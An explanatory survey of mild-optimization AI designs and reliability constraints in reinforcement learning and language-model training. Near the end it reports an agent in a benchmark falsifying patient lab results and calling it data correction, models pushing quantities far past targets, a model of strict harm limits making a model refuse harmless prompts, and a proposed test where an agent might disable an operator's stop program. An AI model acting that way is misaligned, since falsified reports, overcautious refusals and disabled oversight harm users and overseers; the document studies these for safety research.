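Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a design that stays close to ordinary behaviour. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes it. A quantilizer chooses an action as follows:

1. The designer supplies a trusted distribution D over actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one.
2. The AI ranks the actions by expected utility.
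3. It keeps the best share q, measured by probability under D.
4. It picks one of these at random, in proportion to its probability under D.

Discarding the rest makes each remaining action 1/q times as likely as before, so no action a has a probability above D(a)/q. Multiplying by the harm from each action and adding up gives

expected harm ≤ (1/q) × expected harm under D

Suppose people doing a certain job cause a serious accident once in a million attempts. A quantilizer that picks from the top 10% of their actions would cause an accident at most once in 100,000 attempts, and one that picks from the top 1% at most once in 10,000. They reach these rates only if all the dangerous actions are in the group they pick from. A maximizer would cause an accident every time if its top-ranked action was dangerous.

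The designer doesn't have to know which actions are harmful, only that people seldom take them. According to MIRI, quantilizing is the best strategy among those that limit harm in this way. It also gives some protection against the AI delegating its job to a maximizer. If people would build a maximizer in one of every million attempts at the job, a quantilizer with q = 10% would build one in at most one of every 100,000. This protection weakens if people routinely hand such jobs to other AI systems, because delegation is then an ordinary action.

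### Why many nines weaken the bound

A stricter reliability target leaves fewer ordinary plans to choose from. As an illustration, suppose the failure rates of people's plans are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Only a share α of the plans then fail with probability α or less, so an AI that restricts itself to them needs q = α. With the same accident rate of one in a million under D, the bound becomes:

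| Required reliability of each plan | q | Highest possible accident rate |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 99.999% | 0.001% | 1 in 10 |
| 99.9999% | 0.0001% | Every time |

At six nines, the bound no longer rules anything out. The conflict arises only when the target is stricter than what people usually achieve. If 10% of ordinary plans reach five nines, meeting that target multiplies the accident rate by at most ten. If no plan in D reaches the target, lowering q doesn't help, because a quantilizer never takes an action that has zero probability under D.

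The bound also weakens over many separate decisions. With q = 10%, a harmful sequence of six actions can become up to a million times as likely, because each choice can multiply the probability by ten. If the AI ranks whole sequences and chooses once, the factor stays at ten, but the AI has far more options to compare. MIRI lists repeated games among the cases that ordinary quantilizers handle badly.

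Another difficulty arises when ordinary actions have large hidden benefits as well as hidden harms. Suppose half of people's actions have a hidden benefit of 1,000 and the other half a hidden harm of 1,000, so the two cancel out on average. If the harmful half also scores higher on the AI's utility function, a quantilizer with q = 50% takes only harmful actions. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proved that the guarantee holds when hidden benefits have an upper limit and disappears when hidden benefits and harms are both unlimited.

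### Quantilizers in three games

Carey tested the idea in three simulated games in which the agent's score differed from the real aim. The quantilizers learned to imitate the highest-scoring human demonstrations, an imitator learned from all the demonstrations, and an optimizer learned to maximize the score.

| Game | Score | Real aim | Quantilizers compared with the imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Distance to the right | Reach the finish quickly | Somewhat worse |
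| Hopper | Forward lean | Stay up and move forward | Much better at q = 1%, similar at larger q |
| Video Pinball | Points | Points without trapping the ball | Somewhat worse |

The quantilizers beat the optimizer in all three games. In Hopper, for example, the optimizer leaned forward and fell over. But in two of the games, imitating people worked better than quantilizing. The theoretical guarantee applied only to Video Pinball, where the quantilizers did not beat the imitator. The trained agents only approximated true quantilizers, because they learned from a limited number of demonstrations.

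A comment in Forethought's newsletter calls training a quantilizer an open problem. A rough substitute is to draw 100 actions from the base distribution D and take the best, which makes any action at most 100 times as likely as it was under D. The system must be able to sample from D, and it would need about 100,000 draws per decision to find plans that turn up only once in 100,000 draws.

### Aspiration-based agents

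SatisfIA, a research project led by Jobst Heitzig, designs agents that don't maximize anything about the state of the world. Instead, the user specifies an aspiration, a desired value or range for some quantity. For example, a climate-managing AI might have to keep warming between zero and two degrees without reducing global GDP.

A shopping trip shows how such an agent passes its aspiration from one step to the next. The agent should bring home 2.5 apples on average. It can walk to the market, take a bus that arrives in time on two out of three trips, or stay home. At the market, it can buy one or two packs of three apples.

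1. The AI works out which averages remain possible after each action. Walking allows 3 to 6 apples, the bus 2 to 4, and staying at home 0.
2. Suppose it considers the bus and staying at home. Only the bus allows an average of 2.5, so it takes the bus.
3. The aspiration of 2.5 lies a quarter of the way from 2 to 4. If the AI reaches the market, where it can average 3 to 6, it aims a quarter of the way along that range, at 3.75.
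4. It therefore buys two packs with probability 1/4 and one pack otherwise.

The AI reaches the market two times in three, so the overall average is 2/3 × 3.75 = 2.5. If it had considered walking and staying at home instead, neither option alone would have allowed an average of exactly 2.5, so it would have walked with probability 5/6 and bought one pack, which also averages 2.5.

If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, the average outcome is the probability of success. An AI that aims for 95% has no reason to seek 99.999%. If its only useful plan succeeds 99.9% of the time, it brings the average down to 95% by doing nothing about 5% of the time. A designer who doesn't want deliberate failures can instead accept any probability from 95% to 100%, but this also permits the most extreme plan.

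Individual outcomes can differ widely from the average. In the example, the AI comes home with nothing on a third of trips if it takes the bus, and on a sixth if it chooses between walking and staying. An AI could also achieve an average warming of 1°C by tossing a coin to decide between 9°C of cooling and 11°C of warming. SatisfIA's designs therefore add safety criteria for choosing among the actions that satisfy the aspiration.

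Dima and colleagues extend the method to several quantities at once. When several actions would suffice, their agent can favour those that stay close to a default policy, perhaps one learned from people. It can also avoid situations in which a malfunction could make the future very unpredictable. They advise against maximizing or minimizing any of these criteria, because that could bring back the problems of optimization. They suggest using the criteria to make some actions more likely than others.

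The paper also compares its agent with a satisficer. An agent that starts with the goal "at least 95%" may later have a range whose upper end is below the best achievable value, because the algorithm can shrink the range when passing it on. The agent then avoids maximizing in situations where a satisficer could still maximize.

Dima and colleagues proved that their agent meets any achievable aspiration on average if its model of the world is correct, the number of possible states is finite and no state recurs. They also used randomly generated decision trees to measure how long the algorithm takes to find the reference policies it needs. The number of attempts needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of quantities. The tests did not measure whether the agents do less harm than maximizers.

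### Keeping expected utility within a range

*Agents that don’t become maximisers* addresses the worry that a satisficer might rewrite itself as a maximizer. Armstrong proposes an agent that aims for an expected utility within a range, such as 4 to 6, and is indifferent among values in that range.

In his example, three actions are worth 0, 5 and 10. Someone removes one at random, and the agent chooses between the other two. One acceptable policy chooses 0 over 5, 5 over 10 and 10 over 0, which averages 5. The opposite choices also average 5. Every policy that ranks the three actions consistently averages less than 4 or more than 6. An expected utility maximizer always ranks its options consistently, so the agent can't achieve its goal by committing in advance to such a ranking.

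The range rules out the policy with the highest expected utility but still allows the extreme actions that make up that policy. Suppose success is worth 1 and the agent must keep its expected utility between 0.90 and 0.95. It can remove all outside interruption on 93% of occasions, which makes success almost certain, and do nothing on the rest. Its expected utility is then about 0.93. Armstrong acknowledges this failure and says his agent isn't really better than a satisficer in this respect.

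A commenter asked what would stop the agent from acquiring unlimited resources to become 99.999% rather than 99.9% likely to stay in the range. Armstrong replied that the agent could do this but is not required to, because expected utility already accounts for its uncertainty.

The design can also reward ignorance. An agent that wants its belief in a claim to stay between 40% and 60% does better not to watch a video that would show whether the claim is true. As with the planner who refuses a forecast, the problem goes away if the agent can commit beforehand to ignoring what it learns. Armstrong also describes the design as highly unstable, because the agent will usually rewrite itself into something else.

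### A limit on optimization itself

A more general proposal would restrict how strongly developers optimize an AI in the first place. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, published that October, call for such a limit on general-purpose AI. Their argument has five premises:

- Training never produces a system that fully satisfies its objective, because data, computing power and model size are finite.
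- The objective is itself only an approximation of what the developers want.
- Under strong optimization, such gaps can make further improvement on the objective useless or harmful.
- Nobody can tell in advance where that point lies.
- Capable agents tend to resist correction, so passing the point could lead to a permanent loss of control.

The third premise is a form of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For example, suppose the true values of many plans follow a normal distribution with mean 50 and standard deviation 10. The AI measures them correctly, except that an error adds 1,000 to the score of one plan in 10,000.

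| Plans selected by score | Average true value |
|---|---|
| Top 10% | 67.5 |
| Top 1% | 76.4 |
| Top 0.1% | 80.6 |
| Top 0.01% | 50.0 |

Stronger selection helps until plans with errors displace the good ones. If the plans with errors are harmful rather than ordinary, results start to decline earlier and fall further. A designer who doesn't know how common the errors are can't tell how strong the selection should be.

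Maier and colleagues rely on theorems about when this decline occurs. Optimization stays useful if the true value has a heavier tail than the error, and tends to become useless or harmful as the error's tail gets heavier by comparison. They acknowledge that the proofs cover only particular families of distributions. Their claim that harmful over-optimization is a plausible default for general-purpose AI rests on a judgement that errors can grow in many directions the objective doesn't restrict.

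The first premise is sound but weak, since a system can fall slightly short of its objective without being dangerous. The last depends on instrumental convergence, which some philosophers dispute, as Maier and colleagues note. The fourth also makes their remedy hard to apply. They suggest stopping training early or restricting the model's size, but nobody can show that a particular limit lies below the danger point if that point can't be located. Stopping early also widens the gap between the system and its objective that the first premise describes.

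Limiting an AI's training doesn't directly prevent it from seeking certainty. A less capable system with a nine-nines target may still use all the resources it can get, although it will probably find fewer drastic plans.

### Comparing the designs

The table compares the designs on four tests. "Changing the odds" means altering the source of the uncertainty, for example by influencing people who might interrupt the AI.

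| Design | Resource use | Severity of failures | Changing the odds | If the target is out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold with caps | Limited if the caps cover it | Limited only by a separate cap | Allowed unless a cap covers it | No acceptable plan |
| Quantilizer | On average, at most 1/q times ordinary use | Average harm at most 1/q times ordinary harm | At most 1/q times as often as people do it | Acts anyway and may miss the target |
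| Aspiration-based agent | Limited if the aspiration covers it | Depends on the aspiration and safety criteria | Depends on the aspiration and safety criteria | No guarantee |
| Range-limited agent | No limit | No limit | Allowed | All actions are equally acceptable |
| Limited training | Indirect effect | No direct limit | Probably harder to discover | No rule |

The last column matters because strict targets are often out of reach. An aspiration-based agent that can bring home at most six apples can't average seven. If its designer tells it to aim for the nearest achievable value, it aims for six and becomes a maximizer. A range-limited agent that can't reach its range gives every action the same value, so it has no reason to prefer doing nothing to doing something drastic. Both designs need an explicit instruction to stop and report the problem.

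A designer could combine a threshold with a quantilizer. The AI would discard every ordinary plan that misses the target or breaks a cap, then choose at random from the rest in proportion to D. If 40% of ordinary plans remain, the expected harm is at most 2.5 times the ordinary level. If only one in 100,000 remains, the limit rises to 100,000 times that level, so the designer could have the AI refuse any job for which fewer than 1% of ordinary plans qualify. The limit on harm holds even if the AI misjudges how reliable the plans are, because it depends only on the share that remains. But it requires a trustworthy D, which may not exist for a job that nobody has done before.

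## Reliability constraints in training and testing AI systems

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives rewards and gradually adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions. A designer's limit on harm affects the agent only by changing which policies training tends to produce, so the final policy may not meet the limit.

### Three kinds of safety limit

Let C be the total safety cost of one run, such as the damage a robot does, and let d be the budget for that cost. Researchers limit C in three main ways:

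- on average: E[C] ≤ d
- with a chance constraint: P(C ≤ d) ≥ 1 − α
- almost surely: P(C ≤ d) = 1

The average limit is common because it is the easiest to compute with. The almost-sure limit is a chance constraint with α = 0. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes it as a stricter notion of safety. The table shows which policies each limit accepts when the budget is 10 and α is 1%.

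| Policy | Average limit | Chance constraint | Almost-sure limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs 9 on every run | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Costs 150 on 5% of runs, otherwise nothing | Yes | No | No |
| Costs 10,000 on 0.5% of runs, otherwise nothing | No | Yes | No |

Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, compared a limit on average cost with a chance constraint on a simulated power network, where an agent controls a battery and must avoid overloading the lines. The permitted violation probability α was 15%. An average limit can enforce this too, because P(C > d) is never more than E[C]/d, so keeping the average cost below αd is enough. This is stricter than necessary, but the best policy under the average limit earned only 0.2% less than the best one under the chance constraint. The learners differed more in how much data they needed. With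 5,000 samples for each combination of state and action, the chance-constrained learner found the best policy in all 60 trials, while the average-limit learner returned no policy even with 10,000.

Because α stayed at 15%, the comparison doesn't show how much reward an agent loses as the target tightens. The robot among pedestrians slowed down under a stricter collision limit, but it planned its moves rather than learning them. Training the same agent at several values of α and comparing the rewards would test this directly, but strict targets would require a lot of data. In Lu and Yi's formula for a sufficient sample size, the part that ensures safety grows as 1/ρ², where ρ is a safety margin that can't exceed α. If the margin is a fixed share of α, going from 99% to 99.999% reliability multiplies that part by a million. Methods designed for rare failures may need less data.

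In *Constrained Risk-Averse Markov Decision Processes* (2021), Ahmadi, Rosolia and colleagues changed the measure of risk instead. They planned routes for a simulated rover on a grid of 400 cells, where nine obstacles might not be exactly where the map showed them. Routes that minimized average cost led to collisions in 21% of simulations. Minimizing CVaR reduced this to 5%, and minimizing an even more cautious measure, entropic Value-at-Risk, reduced it to 2%. The cautious routes kept further from obstacles. The study reports each route's cost in the risk measure used to plan it, so the figures don't show how much the extra safety added to the cost.

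### Why a yes-or-no limit is hard to learn from

In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues trained a humanoid robot to walk, squat and crawl, and a small drone to avoid obstacles. Their theory covers a chance constraint on the whole run. In practice, learning tended to stall when the agent received only one yes-or-no result per run, possibly because this was too little information.

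They therefore limited the average number of unsafe steps per run, in a smoothed form. If this average is at most α, the probability that a run has any unsafe step is also at most α, by Boole's inequality. This limit can be much stricter than the chance constraint it replaces. A ten-second run has 500 steps, so a robot that falls halfway and stays down has 250 unsafe ones. With α = 1%, such a robot could fall only once in 25,000 runs, although the chance constraint would permit one fall in 100.

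The method led to far fewer violations than a standard algorithm trained only for the task, with comparable rewards. On the squatting task, adding a penalty for unsafe states to the standard algorithm worked about as well, but only with the right penalty, which varied greatly between tasks. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments did not meet some assumptions of their safety guarantee, including the required number of runs.

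### Language models trained to a safety limit

Developers often train language models on human judgements of their answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). An earlier variant, Safe RLHF, scores helpfulness and harm separately and limits the average harm. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, added a statistical test:

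1. Set aside some of the prompts for the test.
2. On the other prompts, train the model to be helpful while keeping its average harm score, plus an allowance for sampling error, below a limit τ.
3. Use the reserved prompts to calculate an upper confidence bound on the average harm score.
4. Return the model if the bound is within the limit. Otherwise, report that there is no solution.

The procedure returns a model that breaks the limit with probability at most β, which plays the same role as β in the scenario approach. The limit applies to an average, so a model can pass even if it occasionally gives a very harmful answer, and a 99.999% guarantee does not mean that 99.999% of answers are acceptable. Using an average also means that extreme confidence requires only a small margin. With 4,000 test answers, the measured average must be about 0.02 standard deviations below the limit for 90%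 confidence and about 0.07 below it for 99.999%.

Chittepu and colleagues trained three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. In one test with β = 10%, they repeated the training 30 times and never got an unsafe model. That result is just enough to rule out a failure rate above 10% with 95% confidence. Checking a five-nines guarantee the same way would take about 300,000 training runs.

Another test used five increasingly strict harm limits, with one run at each. Safe RLHF missed the two strictest limits, while the new method met all five. GPT-4 compared the two methods' answers to 100 prompts and rated the new method's answers more helpful in 55 cases and less helpful in 30, and more harmless in 46 and less harmless in 29. A stricter safety constraint therefore didn't make these answers less helpful.

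### A theorem of certainty and a 91% result

*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) describes InferenceGuard, a program that controls how a language model writes each answer without changing the model's weights. InferenceGuard gives every answer a harm budget and deducts any harm as the text grows. It generates several continuations, keeps the most promising ones and repeats. A small network trained on the model's internal state predicts whether an answer will stay within budget and how helpful it will be.

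Ji and colleagues proved that an optimal policy for a version of this problem with an infinite penalty stays within budget with probability 1, provided that its expected cost is finite. The actual program uses a finite penalty, a limited search and an imperfect predictor. On a standard safety test, it kept 91.04% of answers within budget with Alpaca-7B, a model without safety training, and 100% with Beaver-7B-v3, which had such training. The test has 3,400 prompts, so even a perfect score can rule out only failure rates above about 0.09%. Another model assigned the harm scores, and neither percentage accounts for its mistakes.

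As with a chance constraint, the size of a violation doesn't affect the penalty. If the search finds no safe answer, the penalty is the same for a mildly harmful answer as for a very harmful one.

### Do stricter limits cause more refusals?

A language model can meet a limit on harm by refusing to answer, much as a robot can by braking. ARGS, one of the methods that Ji and colleagues adapted for comparison, stayed safe mainly by giving very short answers, and it scored very poorly for helpfulness. Every method had the same limit on harm, so these results came from how ARGS works and not from a tighter limit. Chittepu and colleagues tightened the limit, but reported only whether each model met it.

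Suppose that 900 of 1,000 prompts are ordinary, and answering any one of them carries a 1 in 100,000 risk of harm. Another 90 are doubtful, with a risk of 1 in 1,000, and the remaining 10 are dangerous, with a risk of 1 in 10. The model refuses the riskiest prompts first.

| Permitted harmful answers, as a share of all prompts | Prompts refused |
|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | None |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 1% |
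| 1 in 100,000 | About 10% |
| 1 in a million | About 90% |

Refusals rise slowly as the risk limit tightens, until the limit is stricter than the risk of an ordinary answer. After that, the model has to refuse most harmless requests. Researchers could find where this happens in a real model by training it at several limits and counting its refusals on a fixed set of harmless prompts.

### Bounded tasks that turn into maximizing

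Some tests examine whether language models stop when they have enough. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) gave two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, simple tasks lasting 100 steps and ran each task ten times. In one task, the model had to keep a quantity near a target despite random changes, and at every step it received a reward that was lower if the quantity was too low or too high. Both models mostly kept the quantity near its target, but when there were two independent quantities, they often pushed one far above its target.

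In one run, GPT-4o mini had already exceeded a target by 301 units when it began adding 15 units, then 20, then 25. By the end it was adding 325 units at a time and was almost 11,000 above the target. In another run, it kept both quantities close to their targets for about 40 steps before one drifted to more than 200 units above its target.

Another task rewarded models for dividing ten units per step between two goals with diminishing returns. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave all ten units to the first goal from step 11 on and finished with totals of 1,076 and 154. A hint to keep the goals balanced helped considerably but didn't prevent every failure.

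Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may either fall back on maximizing or copy their own recent actions. The regular increases of five units fit the second explanation well. In either case, every added unit took the models further from success, so, unlike the AI that recounts its paperclips, they weren't seeking extra certainty. The paper gives examples but no overall failure rates, and both models date from 2024.

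*Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a post by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta about the same work, cites a related study of slot-machine gambling. In that study, language models went bankrupt substantially more often when they could choose their own targets and bets.

### Breaking rules to reach a target

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tests agents in 40 simulated workplaces, where they have a performance target and rules to follow. Li and colleagues first published the benchmark in December 2025 and later added models from 2026. In one scenario, an agent must recruit at least 50 eligible patients a day for a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 patients on file qualify. The model MiniMax-M2.7 changed the laboratory results of the other 25 and described this as correcting data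 errors.

Each scenario has two versions that differ only in the wording of the request. One describes the target as desirable, and the other tells the agent it must ensure the result. Four AI models judged whether each agent had deliberately broken a rule. The table shows five of the twelve models, and the last row combines all twelve.

| Model | Violations when the target is desirable | Violations when the target is mandatory |
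|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 25.0% | 17.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.0% | 42.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 27.5% | 45.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 56.4% | 69.2% |
| All twelve | 29% | 34% |

Making the target mandatory raised the violation rate by about four percentage points overall, but lowered it for some models. Li and colleagues suggest that a direct order may trigger a model's refusal training, while a softer request does not. Other details of the scenario had a much larger effect. In two nearly identical data-analysis tasks, models broke the rules in 66.7% of runs when preparing a journal submission and in 4.5% when preparing a grant renewal.

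When asked to judge their own runs afterwards, seven of the eleven models that broke rules called at least 82% of their violations unethical, so ignorance of the rules doesn't explain most violations. Newer models were not reliably safer. The violation rate rose from 6.3% for GPT-5.1 to 21.2% for GPT-5.5, and from 40.0% to 62.8% between two versions of Grok. It fell in five of the nine model families, but none of those decreases was clearly larger than sampling error.

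The scenarios are artificial, and no human checked the AI judges. Claude Opus 4.7's perfect record is also compatible with a failure rate of up to 8.8% in such scenarios. Even so, the patient-recruitment case shows that an unreachable target can lead an agent to cheat. The agent had no honest way to succeed, so it changed the records used to measure its success.

### Changing only the required probability

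Telling an agent to "ensure" a result makes the instruction more forceful but doesn't state a reliability target. An experiment to isolate the effect of the target would keep the task, tools and other wording the same and change only the target, from 90% to 99%, 99.9% and 99.99%.

Suppose an agent has to deliver a correct file. Its first draft is wrong 5% of the time, and each check removes 90% of the remaining errors. The four targets require zero, one, two and three checks. In a second version, an operator's program also stops one run in 200 before the file is finished, and the agent can disable that program. The agent can still reach 99% by checking, but not 99.9%. At the two strictest targets, it must disable the program, report that it can't meet the target, or fall short.

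The possible explanations predict different results:

- A cost minimizer adds one check per nine and leaves the program alone until the target rules this out.
- A probability maximizer uses every useful check and disables the program even at 90%.
- An agent that reacts to the tone of the request becomes more drastic even in the first version, where a few checks are enough.

Researchers could tell another group of agents to be "extremely reliable" without giving a number, which would help separate the effect of tone from the effect of the target. The experiment wouldn't need millions of runs, because the researchers set the failure rates themselves and only have to observe which actions the agents choose. With 500 runs per target, an increase from 5% to 10% in the share of agents that disable the program would be about three standard errors.
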